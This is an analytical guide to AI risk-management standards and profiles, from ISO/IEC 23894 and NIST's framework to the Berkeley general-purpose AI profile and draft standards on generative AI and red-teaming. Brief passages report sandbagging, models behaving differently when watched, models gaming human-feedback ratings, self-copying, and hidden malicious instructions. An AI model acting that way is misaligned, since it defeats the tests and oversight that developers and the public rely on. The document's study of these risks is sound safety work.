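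If none of the options reduces a risk far enough, the organisation should carry out a risk-benefit analysis of the remaining risk. It could therefore accept a risk above its limit. If the recruiters caught only 60% in both groups, leaving 80 extra rejections, the company could still decide that the filter's benefits outweighed them. The standard does not specify whose benefits count, so the company could weigh its own savings against the applicants' lost jobs.

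### Monitoring and records

The sub-clause on monitoring also only refers to ISO 31000. Most of the AI-specific advice on monitoring is in the sub-clause on records. Under that sub-clause, organisations should set up a system to collect and verify information about a product during and after its introduction, and should review public information about similar products. They should use both to look for new risks and for old risks that are no longer acceptable. If they find any, they should reassess the risk and reconsider their earlier controls.

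In the filter's second year, the recruiters are busier and catch only 70% of the mistakes in both groups. The residual risk rises from 40 to 60, which exceeds the company's limit even though the software has not changed. More applicants could also push the risk over the limit. With 7,000 qualified applicants in group A and the original 80% catch rate, the residual risk would be 56. The company learns of such increases only if it repeats its test, and the standard does not specify how often to do so.

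The records should let a reader trace each risk through the whole process. As well as the documents from the earlier steps, they should at least contain:

- a description of the system and its intended use
- the method of assessment
- the people and organisations who carried it out
- the terms of reference and the date
- the release status of the assessment
- the degree to which the organisation met its objectives.

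The names and dates let an outsider check whether the company chose the limit of 50 before it saw the test results. But the outsider needs access to the record, and "release status" seems to mean only that the company should note whether it has released the assessment.

### The life cycle in Annex C

The table in Annex C maps the risk process to the stages of an AI system's life, from inception through development, deployment and operation to re-evaluation and retirement. It is an example, so organisations can arrange their work differently. At inception, the governing body considers whether the system fits the organisation's values, and the project team sets criteria, identifies risk sources and plans treatment. During development, the team tests the treatment plan and adjusts it. Retirement starts a new round of the process with its own criteria, because withdrawing a system can also cause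 harm. For example, if the company drops its filter after five years, it may no longer have enough recruiters who can sort applications by hand.

The table also shows that organisations should repeat risk assessment throughout a system's life. This is probably its most useful lesson for a company that treats risk assessment as a form to complete before launch.

Under Annex C, treatment continues during development until the residual risk meets the criteria, but the organisation may also change the criteria in response to feedback. When the company finds in its second year that the residual risk is 60, it can therefore improve the human review or raise its limit to 75. This flexibility deserves some suspicion, although a new law or better evidence about harm can be a good reason to change a criterion. The best protection against unjustified changes is a record of who changed the limit, when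 and why, preferably with approval from someone who has no stake in the filter.

### Methods from IEC 31010

IEC 31010, *Risk management — Risk assessment techniques*, which the IEC and ISO published jointly in 2019, catalogues 42 techniques for the ISO 31000 process. It sorts them into ten groups, ranging from brainstorming to game theory, and compares their uses and limitations. ISO/IEC 23894 does not list it in its references or bibliography, so a company that reads only the AI standard may never hear of it.

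The catalogue includes a principle for setting the limit, which is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Usually, an organisation applying ALARP sets two levels. A risk above the upper level is unacceptable, and a risk below the lower level needs no further work. Between them, the organisation keeps reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Suppose the company set its upper level at 50 and its lower level at 5. Its residual risk of 40 would fall between them, so it would have to consider further reductions. If retraining the filter could halve the gap between the groups from four points to two at low cost, reducing the residual risk to 20, the company should retrain it.

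Other entries help with the analysis. An event tree follows an initial event through its possible outcomes and multiplies the probabilities along each branch. The filter has a 12% chance of rejecting a qualified applicant in group A, and the recruiter has a 20% chance of missing the mistake, so 2.4% of these applicants end up wrongly rejected. For other qualified applicants, the figure is 1.6%. The difference is 0.8% of 5,000, the same 40 as before. Human reliability analysis examines how often people make errors in a task and what makes errors more likely. The company could have used it to see that its recruiters' 80% catch rate might not hold in a busy year.

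Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain a result is. A computer draws each uncertain input at random from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The company's sample of 1,000 applicants leaves the gap between the groups quite uncertain. Even if the 80% catch rate is exactly right, the true residual risk has roughly a 30% chance of being above 50, so it is much less certain that the filter passes. The company has to decide how sure it wants to be, and it could also pay for a larger sample.

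The IEC 31010 catalogue has no entry for measuring bias in a machine-learning system, although Annex A of the AI standard refers readers to a technical report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 24027. According to IEC 31010, its techniques can help with setting risk criteria. The company can use them to work out what a limit of 50 would cost and whom it would affect. It can also gather the views of applicants and recruiters through a structured survey, but someone still has to decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable.

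The techniques also need evidence. According to IEC 31010, they are most useful when a situation is moderately complex and some information is available. For very novel problems with little past experience, conventional techniques "might not be useful or meaningful", and people may have to combine several to get a partial understanding, then rely on judgement. The techniques suit the hiring filter well because it makes thousands of similar decisions a year and the company can count the filter's mistakes. They are much less suited to a new ability in a general-purpose model, since it has no past record.

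## Profiles that adapt the guidance to general-purpose models

Unlike the company with the hiring filter, the developer of a general-purpose model often can't say exactly what its product is for or count its mistakes. Several groups have tried to help by writing profiles, which adapt general risk guidance to one kind of technology or user. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written one that covers the whole risk management process for general-purpose models.

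### Why the older guidance needs adapting

Ziosi and colleagues published their list of open problems in April 2026. They reviewed the literature on each stage of the risk process, from planning to treatment. For each stage, they describe what it involves, what organisations do now, what frontier AI makes harder and which problems remain unsolved. They suggest who should work on each problem, such as developers, regulators or standards bodies. They propose no solutions, and they left out consultation, monitoring and record-keeping to keep the project manageable.

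Their first argument for adaptation is that committees largely developed ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 before frontier AI emerged. The examples in ISO/IEC 23894, such as vehicles, robots and face recognition, support this claim. The standard has no example for a developer to start from when assessing whether a chatbot could help somebody plan an attack.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems by cause, because different causes need different responses. Some problems exist because scientists have not reached a consensus, for instance on how to anticipate the misuse of a model whose abilities depend on its prompts and tools. Others arise because AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management, as would happen if a company chose its risk criteria after seeing the test results. The rest are failures of implementation, where organisations don't consistently follow a practice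 that people agree is good. For example, many developers publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits, but others do not.

A profile can do little about gaps in the science, but it can do more about the other two causes by turning established risk management practices into instructions that AI developers can follow and outsiders can compare with what the developers did.

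### The NIST framework and how it lines up with ISO/IEC 23894

The Berkeley profile takes its layout from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which divides the work into four functions. For the hiring filter, they would look like this:

- **Govern:** the company decides who is responsible for the filter's risks and who can switch it off.
- **Map:** it works out what the filter is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
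- **Measure:** it tests the filter and finds the gap between group A and the other applicants.
- **Manage:** it decides whether to go ahead, adds human review and watches whether the review keeps working.

NIST divides each function into numbered subcategories, each of which briefly states an outcome an organisation should achieve. Map 1.5, for example, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A separate Playbook suggests ways to achieve these outcomes.

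NIST also hosts a crosswalk, a table that matches the four functions to the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894. The earliest version, NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023), was a draft that used the final draft of the ISO standard. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the current version dates from 14 August 2025 and comes from INCITS/AI, a US standards committee. In simplified form it looks like this:

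| NIST function | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|
| Govern | Most of Clause 5, including leadership, roles and resources |
| Map | Scope, context and risk criteria; most of risk identification; risk analysis; records |
| Measure | Risk criteria; identification of existing controls; analysis of consequences and likelihood; risk evaluation; monitoring; records |
| Manage | Putting the framework into practice; risk treatment; monitoring; records |

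The two documents cover mostly the same topics but organise them differently. Risk criteria and the analysis of consequences and likelihood each appear under both Map and Measure. An organisation that already follows the ISO process can therefore reuse most of its work, but can't simply rename the steps.

The crosswalk lists one ISO clause, on communication and consultation, as having no counterpart in the NIST framework. This is odd, because NIST has a category on engaging with people outside the team, and the crosswalk matches a related ISO clause, on *establishing* communication and consultation, to NIST's Govern function. The missing match does not mean that a company following NIST can skip consultation. Sections whose headings do match may still give different advice.

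### Whom the Berkeley profile addresses

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models, but evaluators, regulators and firms that build products on those models can also use parts of it. The team published version 1.0 in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025, after workshops, interviews and public drafts. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two funders of AI safety work, paid for the work. Some of the advice first appeared in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), which helps explain the profile's emphasis on catastrophes.

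The profile covers research models and models that a developer plans to use only internally, because anyone with access could misuse them. It also covers models whose developers intend to publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model. The profile doesn't cover small systems with one purpose, such as a hiring filter that a company builds from scratch.

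The guidance is set out in four long tables, one for each NIST function. Each row covers one subcategory, with advice for general-purpose models and further reading. Much of the text is excerpted from NIST's own documents, and a few rows add nothing to them. Like ISO, the profile uses "should" for recommendations, so it contains no requirements for an auditor to certify. But it describes nine steps as the minimum expected of its users. The last column of the table below gives an approximate match.

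| High-priority step | NIST subcategory | Closest part of ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|
| Check or update the other eight steps before each major decision to go ahead | Manage 1.1 | Risk evaluation |
| Take on the risk tasks that the organisation is able, or best placed, to do | Govern 2.1 | Roles and responsibilities |
| Set thresholds for unacceptable risk | Map 1.5 | Risk criteria |
| List foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts | Map 1.1 | Scope and risk identification |
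| Find out whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm | Map 5.1 | Risk identification and analysis |
| Use red-teams to look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Measure 1.1 | Risk identification and analysis |
| Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 | Monitoring and records |
| Reduce risk throughout the model's life | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 | Risk treatment |
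| Report the risks to people inside and outside the organisation | Govern 4.2 | Recording and reporting |

The first step in the table makes the others much more effective. A developer that follows it revisits its thresholds and its list of misuses before paying for a large training run, and again before release. A developer could reasonably do the same under ISO/IEC 23894, but the standard does not tie the risk process to those decisions.

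### Foreseeable misuse

ISO/IEC 23894 recommends a scope that reflects the purpose of the AI system. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers identify reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses beyond a model's original purpose, or for a model with no specific purpose. Their examples include disinformation and help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To identify effects on people, they suggest going through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and asking how the model could affect each right.

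The profile recommends that developers consider possible uses from the planning stage and possible misuses at every major stage. They should revisit both at important milestones or at least once a year, whichever comes first. The team should include product, security, legal, policy and marketing staff, among others. For risks that arise from a model's interaction with society, it could add social scientists and historians. After release, developers can learn about new misuses by monitoring how customers use the model.

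This provides much of the systematic listing of misuses that Ziosi and colleagues found lacking. A developer can put the dates in its calendar, and an outsider with access to its records can check whether the meetings took place. But the profile can't ensure that the list is complete. The word "foreseeable" also lets a developer argue after an accident that nobody could have predicted it.

### One step in three documents

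The advice on how much risk to accept shows what each document adds. In the earlier hospital example, the flawed model carries a 1% chance of an attack that injures 500 patients. The developer expects to lose $1 million by releasing the model and $20 million by delaying it.

| Document | What it recommends | What the developer might write |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894, with ISO 31000 | Decide how much risk to take in light of your objectives, your knowledge of AI and your ability to deal with what goes wrong | "We accept an expected loss of up to $5 million per release." |
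| NIST framework | Determine and document your risk tolerance, and stop safely if catastrophic risks are present | "We accept an expected loss of up to $5 million, and we stop if a catastrophe threatens." |
| Berkeley profile | Rule out any substantial probability of severe harm without adequate safeguards, and consider what society finds unacceptable | "We do not release a model that gives working help with attacks on hospitals." |

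With the limit in the first row, the developer can release the model, because $1 million is less than $5 million.

The NIST text may not stop it either. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is occurring or there are catastrophic risks, NIST recommends that the organisation safely halt development and deployment until it has the risks under control. A 1% chance of an attack is hardly imminent harm, nobody has been hurt yet, and the developer could argue that 500 injuries are not a catastrophe.

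The Berkeley profile makes the release much harder to defend. Its thresholds apply to "significant" and "severe" outcomes as well as catastrophic ones. They should also reflect widely shared views on unacceptable risk to users, communities and society, not only the company's own tolerance. This improves on ISO/IEC 23894, under which a developer could judge the injuries by purely financial criteria. The profile also recommends deciding which uses to prohibit, and attacks on hospitals would be an obvious candidate.

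However, the profile doesn't define "substantial probability". One developer could decide that 1% is substantial and another that it isn't, and both could claim to have followed the advice. The profile narrows the question to how likely and severe the harm is and whether the safeguards are adequate, but each developer still answers it for itself.

Barrett and colleagues suggest a margin of safety, like those engineers use in other fields, for models that may have unknown abilities. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous if it can complete 10 of the 20 stages of a simulated attack. With a margin, the developer might act when a model completes 6, because users could find better prompts than the testers did. The profile gives no method for choosing the size of the margin.

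The profile is more helpful when nobody can calculate a risk's likelihood, a case that ISO/IEC 23894 leaves open. Under the profile, the developer should describe such a risk in words, keep it on a list and return to it later, especially if the harm could be severe. The developer should also consider the size of a possible harm when setting priorities, even if its likelihood is very uncertain. This prevents the common mistake of dropping a risk from the assessment because it has no number.

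### Red-teaming and scaling up

Barrett and colleagues recommend using red-teams, groups of people who probe a system as an adversary would, to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses in general-purpose models. For frontier models, the subjects they probe include weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal harms such as discrimination.

Developers should test both an early version of the model and the final version, since further training can introduce new abilities. They should bring in independent testers where they lack the expertise themselves. Testers may need deeper access than ordinary users have, because someone who can only use a chat window may miss a great deal. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers should try to remove the safeguards by further training, because anyone who downloads the model could do the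 same.

The profile cites advice from the AI company Anthropic that experts need more than 100 hours with a model to understand its abilities in one subject. The five subjects above would therefore take more than 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. Anthropic published the 100-hour figure in 2023, so it is a rough guide at best for newer models, but outsiders can still compare it with a developer's claim to have "red-teamed" a model. The profile also quotes a warning that shallow testing can create false assurance.

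The profile acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be difficult or impossible to detect, even with thorough testing. Version 1.1 also discusses sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability in a test. A red-team exercise that finds no dangerous abilities is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it might seem, particularly if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

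Perhaps the most specific advice in the profile is that developers should increase the computing power they use to train frontier models in small steps, for example by no more than three times at once, and test the model after each step. A developer whose last model took 10^25 operations to train would need three steps to reach 10^26, because two threefold steps would only reach nine times the original. It would therefore train and test two intermediate models before the final one.

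This could take a lot of computing power. If the developer spaced the steps evenly and trained both intermediate models from scratch, the two together would use about 68% as much as the final model. Pausing a single training run to test the unfinished model would use far less, but an unfinished model may not behave like the finished one. The argument for intermediate tests is that a dangerous ability may show up in a weak form first, when it is easier to deal with. The tests would be much less useful if abilities mostly appeared without warning. The argument for testing early therefore also draws on evidence that some apparently sudden abilities look gradual when researchers measure them differently.

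The threefold rule also covers only growth in training, so it would not apply to a model that becomes riskier after release because a customer connects it to new tools. For such changes, the profile relies on monitoring and on repeating the risk assessment when someone discovers an important new ability.

### Staged release

According to the profile, developers should plan to release models gradually or offer access only through a service they control. For example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, and Meta gave only certain researchers full access to its model OPT-175B. A developer that runs the service itself can watch for misuse, block users or withdraw the model.

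A developer loses those options once it publishes the weights, because people can keep their copies. Developers that want to publish the weights of a model at or near the frontier should therefore start with a closed or controlled release. They should publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over "a sufficient time period" and they are confident enough that they can manage the risks. The profile suggests that it may be appropriate to judge whether a model is near the frontier by comparing it with others whose weights are public, so the best of those could count as a frontier model even if closed models are well ahead.

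Many researchers would object that open weights let outsiders study a model and check its maker's claims. Barrett and colleagues accept that openness has great value, but argue that developers can provide much of that value through better disclosure, access for outside evaluators and the release of smaller models. This seems right for checking a developer's safety claims, which an evaluator with deep access could do. It is less convincing for a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers to keep patients' data private. A smaller open model may or may not be good enough for that hospital.

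The missing definition of "sufficient" matters more here than elsewhere because the decision is irreversible. A developer could follow the advice by waiting either two weeks or two years. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge whether the developer had done enough. For example, xAI released its model Grok-1 in stages before publishing the weights, but the authors, who cite this case, do not know what safety testing it did in between.

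### Dividing the work between developers

In the earlier tutoring app example, the model's developer, the firm that built the app and the school each know different things about the risks. ISO/IEC 23894 gives little help with dividing the work between them. Under the Berkeley profile, an organisation should take responsibility for a risk task if it has, or could develop, the information and ability to do something useful, or if it is much better placed than the others in the chain.

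For the tutoring app, the division would look roughly like this:

- The model's developer tests for dangerous abilities, works out foreseeable misuses, adds safeguards and tells the firm about the model's risks and the limits of its knowledge.
- The firm assesses the risks of using the model with children, asks the developer for any information it lacks, and reports serious faults and incidents back to it.
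- If the firm trains the model further on its own lesson material, it should also consider the testing that the profile recommends for model developers, because further training can change what a model does.

The principle assigns the expensive tests to the model's developer, which has the knowledge to run them. It would be wasteful for a thousand small firms each to test the same model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and most of them couldn't do it well. The principle also makes it harder for the developer to argue that everything its customers do is their own responsibility.

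But the firm cannot make the developer answer its questions. A contract could help, and the profile includes NIST's suggestion that organisations negotiate the right to evaluate a supplier's processes. A large customer might get such a clause, but a firm with ten employees will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms and then decide whether the published information is good enough for an app that children will use.

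The profile suggests that a company consider "three lines of defence", which separate the people who take risks from those who check them. The research team is responsible for the risks of its own work and reports to the chief executive. A risk management team and an internal audit team check that work, and both report to the board of directors. ISO/IEC 23894 does not suggest this kind of independence. If the research team discovered the flaw in the hospital example and wanted to release the model anyway, the risk team could object directly to the board.

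### Evidence from use

Barrett and colleagues tried a draft of version 1.1 on new foundation models and published the results separately. The test was retrospective, so it could show whether the instructions were clear enough to apply to a real model, but not whether they would have changed a developer's decisions. Barrett and colleagues had also written the instructions, so they were likely to find them clearer than other people would.

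There is little public evidence of wider use. The OECD's online catalogue of AI tools includes the profile under its older title, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS) and Foundation Models*, but lists no use cases for it. Users have to submit use cases themselves, so their absence is only weak evidence that nobody uses the profile.

Developers may also follow some of the profile's advice without having read it, because the authors took part of it from what leading companies already did, with examples from OpenAI, DeepMind and Hugging Face. This makes the profile realistic, since at least one company has managed to do many of the things it recommends. It also means that the companies partly set the standard by which others might judge them. For example, the comparisons behind the recommended effort for red-teaming come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own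 work. The authors justify the margin of safety, however, by pointing to safety engineering in other fields.

### NIST's generative profile and the Shanghai framework

NIST published a related document, the Generative AI Profile, on 26 July 2024. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the profile identifies twelve areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions. It covers systems that generate text, images and other content, and many of its actions suit companies that buy AI as well as those that build it. A bank that licenses a chatbot could use its advice on assessing suppliers, but most of the Berkeley profile would be irrelevant to the bank. The Berkeley profile is more useful to developers of frontier models who need guidance on training in steps and publishing weights. It also reproduces many of NIST's actions, so these developers do not have to choose between the two.

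The generative profile changes NIST's wording on when to stop, from cases where "catastrophic risks are present" in 2023 to cases where "large-scale risks could occur" in 2024. A developer could more easily be expected to stop under the later wording, because a risk only has to be possible and large. Taken literally, though, it could apply to almost any widely used model.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, rates the NIST framework as moderately prescriptive because it suggests technical controls but has no mandates. The Berkeley profile is more detailed, but could be described the same way.

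In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, published their own framework for frontier AI in 2025. It uses "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings, so a developer knows in advance when to strengthen its safeguards and when to stop. The Berkeley profile's margin of safety has a similar purpose but does not set out separate levels of response. Ziosi and colleagues list both among the independent proposals for managing frontier AI risk, together with one by Campos and colleagues that borrows from nuclear power and aviation. They worry that so many separate efforts could duplicate work and leave people unsure which guidance to apply. (Their own team includes people from Concordia AI and from the Berkeley centre behind the profile.)

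### Agents and other changes in 2026

The Berkeley authors wanted their guidance to stay usable for ten years, but parts of it went out of date much sooner. Version 1.1 describes reporting duties under a US executive order that the government revoked on 20 January 2025, the same month the profile came out. They had expected to need updates, and CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls version 1.1 the first annual update. Ziosi and colleagues were still citing the 2025 edition in April 2026.

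The biggest omission in version 1.1 was AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks by themselves. It lists some of their risks, but its authors thought the technology was too new for much practical advice and left the subject for later. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the Berkeley centre published a separate 67-page profile on agents in February 2026. Its six authors, five of whom had worked on version 1.1, argue that a model-centred approach is inadequate for systems that make their own decisions. For example, if a chatbot gives bad advice about a payment, the user can still decide against it, but an agent with access to the account may already have sent the money. Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, a notice for the launch event, adds that agents share many risks with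 other advanced AI. A developer of agents will therefore probably need both profiles.

NIST is also revising its main framework, and on 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The Berkeley profile's tables follow the numbering of the framework's 2023 edition, so if NIST rearranges the subcategories, someone will have to match the profile's advice to them again.

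None of these profiles and frameworks is an ISO document, and no national standards bodies voted on them. The Berkeley profile is meant to help developers use ISO/IEC 23894, and the Berkeley researchers have published a mapping to the standard's clauses, but following the profile gives a company no formal status under ISO's rules. Such documents can be published faster than official standards. The Berkeley researchers could publish advice on agents about a year after deciding that they knew too little to give any, while official standards for generative and frontier AI still have to pass through committee drafts and national votes.

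## Standards being drafted for generative and frontier AI

Standards bodies have started several projects on the problems that the Berkeley profile addresses. The table gives the latest stage listed for each.

| Project | Subject | Latest listed stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Committee draft, out for comment from 8 May 2026 |
| INCITS 594202x (US) | Risks unique to frontier AI | Call for participants, 16 June 2026 |
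| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 1 | Terms for generative AI | Draft amendment, 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Preparatory stage, August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing of generative text systems | Preparatory stage, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Data for incident reports | Preparatory stage, June 2026 |
| prEN 18228 (Europe) | Risk management under the EU's AI Act | Enquiry, from 7 May 2026 |

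SC 42 does not appear to be revising ISO/IEC 23894. In June 2026 its catalogue listed the 2023 edition with no successor, and ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, which would put the next review in 2028. The committee is adding related documents instead. A company that wants official guidance on its chatbot will eventually need ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 (which supplements ISO 31000) and TS 25568 (which supplements both).

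### What the committee thought was missing

TS 25568 will be a Technical Specification on the risks of generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. SC 42 circulated the proposal, ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), on 29 October 2024, and members had until 22 January 2025 to vote. The project leader named in the proposal was Qing An of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that develops its own large language models.

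ISO's form asks proposers to compare their idea with existing standards. The comparison is frank about ISO/IEC 23894, which was then less than two years old:

- It has no objectives specific to generative AI.
- It has no risk sources specific to generative AI.
- Its risk analysis is too coarse, because it does not set out which consequences to look for or which factors make them more likely.

The proposal adds that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for generative AI and that no ISO standard identifies who should deal with generative AI's risks. It says that making a company responsible for a stage it cannot control would be inefficient.

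The criticism of the risk analysis is the most important, because most of a chatbot's possible harms are much harder to define and count than the hiring filter's wrongful rejections. The criticism of the objectives is weaker, since fairness and privacy matter for a chatbot as much as for any other AI. But the objectives in ISO/IEC 23894 leave out some serious harms, such as attacks that people carry out with a model's help.

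### What TS 25568 would contain

An outline that ISO/IEC circulated with the proposal lists eight objectives and compares each with its counterpart in conventional AI.

| Objective | Compared with conventional AI | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Human autonomy | Refined | Models that pursue the wrong goal or behave differently when people are watching |
| No catastrophic threat from generated knowledge | New | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, and false information at scale |
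| No large-scale incitement or deception | Greater impact | Exploiting people's trust, causing addiction, encouraging self-harm |
| Accuracy | New | Untrue or invented content |
| Privacy and copyright | Refined | Personal data or protected works in the training data or the output |
| Transparency, explainability and accountability | Greater impact | People who do not realise they are dealing with an AI |
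| Fairness | Greater impact | Biased content, or a system that works worse for some groups |
| Security and resilience | Refined | Malicious instructions hidden in text that the system reads |

The objective on catastrophic threats fills the gap relevant to the hospital example because it names hacking, malware and phishing, which should prompt a developer to consider attacks on hospitals.

Other parts of the outline were still rough. "Human autonomy" sounds like it is about people's freedom to decide, but the text under it is about keeping control of the model. The objective on incitement and deception uses the term "specification gaming", but AI researchers use that term for a system that satisfies the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose. One sentence reads "Generated knowledge shall fully consider its impact on ethics and morality". Knowledge cannot consider anything,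 and an auditor could not verify a requirement to "fully consider" something, so the sentence would probably breach ISO's own drafting rules.

A more serious problem is that the accuracy objective calls for content that is both truthful and consistent with "mainstream social values". If most people in a country believe a false account of a war, a chatbot cannot do both. The outline does not specify which should take priority, and members of an international committee may well disagree about that.

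The next part lists 21 risk sources across the life cycle. The only new ones are the generated content itself and reinforcement learning with human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. According to the outline, a model trained this way can learn to manipulate the ratings and to act differently when people are not supervising it.

For nine of the 21 risk sources, the outline states only that they are the same as in conventional AI. Two of the nine are test data and how an organisation carries out its tests. This is hard to accept, because the testers of a general-purpose model first have to work out which dangerous abilities to look for, whereas the hiring filter either rejects an applicant or doesn't. And if the model behaves differently under supervision, as the outline warns, the test results could be wrong in the most important cases.

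#### Who is responsible for misuse?

A second table assigns the risk sources to different parties. It assigns problems with training data and methods to data providers, foundation model developers and those who train these models further. It assigns malicious use to the AI provider and to regulators, which is odd because the standard is addressed to organisations. The reasoning is that a model's developer has difficulty managing malicious users, while the company that runs the platform or service can see what they do and block them.

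That is sensible when a company is both developer and provider, as with a chatbot on its own website. It works badly for a model with published weights, because there may be no provider monitoring its use and the table gives the developer no responsibility for malicious use. The Berkeley profile handles this better because it calls for the developer to test for misuse before deciding whether to publish the weights.

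The table also has a misleading heading, which refers to those "facing" the risks, while the table lists the organisations meant to deal with them. For example, it omits hospital patients, who face the risk of a cyberattack.

#### The unwritten clauses and the timetable

The outline had headings for analysing the consequences and likelihood of harm under each objective, but no text beneath them. The clauses on risk treatment and controls were also empty. These were the parts of the existing standards that the proposal had criticised most. For the hospital flaw, a developer could have used the outline to name the objective and the risk source, but not to estimate or reduce the risk.

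Presumably the committee has since written these clauses. The committee draft went out for comment on 8 May 2026, just over 18 months after the proposal, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for the ISO/IEC project. The scope had not changed since 2024. ISO's page showed the project at the same stage in June. A comment period lasts at most 16 weeks, so this one should have ended by late August. The latest date in the proposal's project plan is 20 January 2027, probably the target for publication.

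### A US project on frontier AI

On 16 June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write a standard on the "unique risks" of frontier AI, such as advanced cyber and biological threats. INCITS, a US standards developer that ANSI accredits, is responsible for the work, which will cover the whole risk management life cycle for the most advanced general-purpose models.

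This document is much narrower in scope than TS 25568. A bank with a customer service chatbot has to consider invented answers and leaked personal data, but would have little use for advice on biological weapons. A frontier developer would need both documents.

ANSI does not say who proposed the project. It quotes Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, and Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers. Meserole was also due to moderate a session on the subject at ANSI's July summit, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the Berkeley centre behind the profile. The industry therefore has a prominent part in the work, which could make the standard more practical but would also mean that companies help write the rules used to judge them.

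ANSI also does not mention a link to any ISO project. A link could easily develop, because the same INCITS committee prepares the US position for SC 42 and could later propose its text there.

It is not clear how much of the standard needs to be new. The Frontier Model Forum argues that conventional risk management may be inadequate for some severe risks, partly because developers have to prepare for abilities that do not exist yet. ANSI (2026) reported that speakers at the July summit treated risk assessment as established practice and saw much of the remaining work as fitting AI into existing systems of governance. These views are compatible, but they would lead to different standards. A standard that keeps the steps and terms of ISO 31000 would let a company compare its frontier risks with its other risks. Starting afresh could suit frontier developers better, but it would add another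 set of terms.

### Terms, tests and incident reports

SC 42 is also adding to ISO/IEC 22989, its standard for AI terms. The draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), defines an "AI model" as a model used in an AI system. It treats "generative AI" as a field of research and development and uses "generative AI system" for the products. TS 25568 depends on this distinction because a company can assess the risks of a system but hardly those of a research field.

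The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), applies an older software testing series to AI and bases the choice of tests on a system's risks. Part 7, ISO/IEC's *Red teaming*, will define terms and describe how to plan and carry out a red-team exercise on any kind of AI. SC 42 registered the project on 15 April 2025, and the German standards institute's web entry (DIN, *Red teaming*) still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026.

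Part 8, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, is more specific. It will contain requirements as well as guidance, treat safety as part of quality, and explain how to interpret and document results. It builds on part 7, the red-teaming document, so delays to that part could delay part 8 too. Judging by its title, it will cover only text-to-text systems, not those that work with images or sound.

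These documents would make it easier to check a developer's claim that it has "red-teamed" a model. At present, the term can mean one afternoon of testing by three employees or several months of testing by outside experts. Developers who claim to follow a shared method would at least have to describe what they did. But neither document's scope includes setting a level of danger at which a developer should withhold a model.

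ISO/IEC 25870 will specify the information that belongs in a report of an AI incident. In its proposal, *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, BSI argued that new laws were starting to require incident reports and that organisations needed to collect the data consistently. The project now has a narrower title, *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*. The title and scope do not suggest that it will settle who has to report or how soon.

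Common data would still help with a weakness in ISO/IEC 23894, which recommends learning from incidents elsewhere but depends on other organisations to describe them. If two hospitals suffer attacks involving the same model and only one records the model's version, nobody can tell whether the same flaw was to blame. The standard will be less useful for near misses. Garris, in *ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides for a workshop on AI incidents, describes its subject as incidents related to harm. A model that gets out of its test environment and does no damage might therefore fall outside it, although other developers would want to know. (Garris calls the document a Draft International Standard, a name for texts at the enquiry stage, but ISO's page still showed the earlier preparatory stage in June 2026.)

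### The European draft on risk management

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard in February 2024 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, 2024). The committee responsible for that edition has also written a separate draft standard on the same subject, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228). The European Commission requested it to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which is concerned with harm to people. According to its scope, the draft "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

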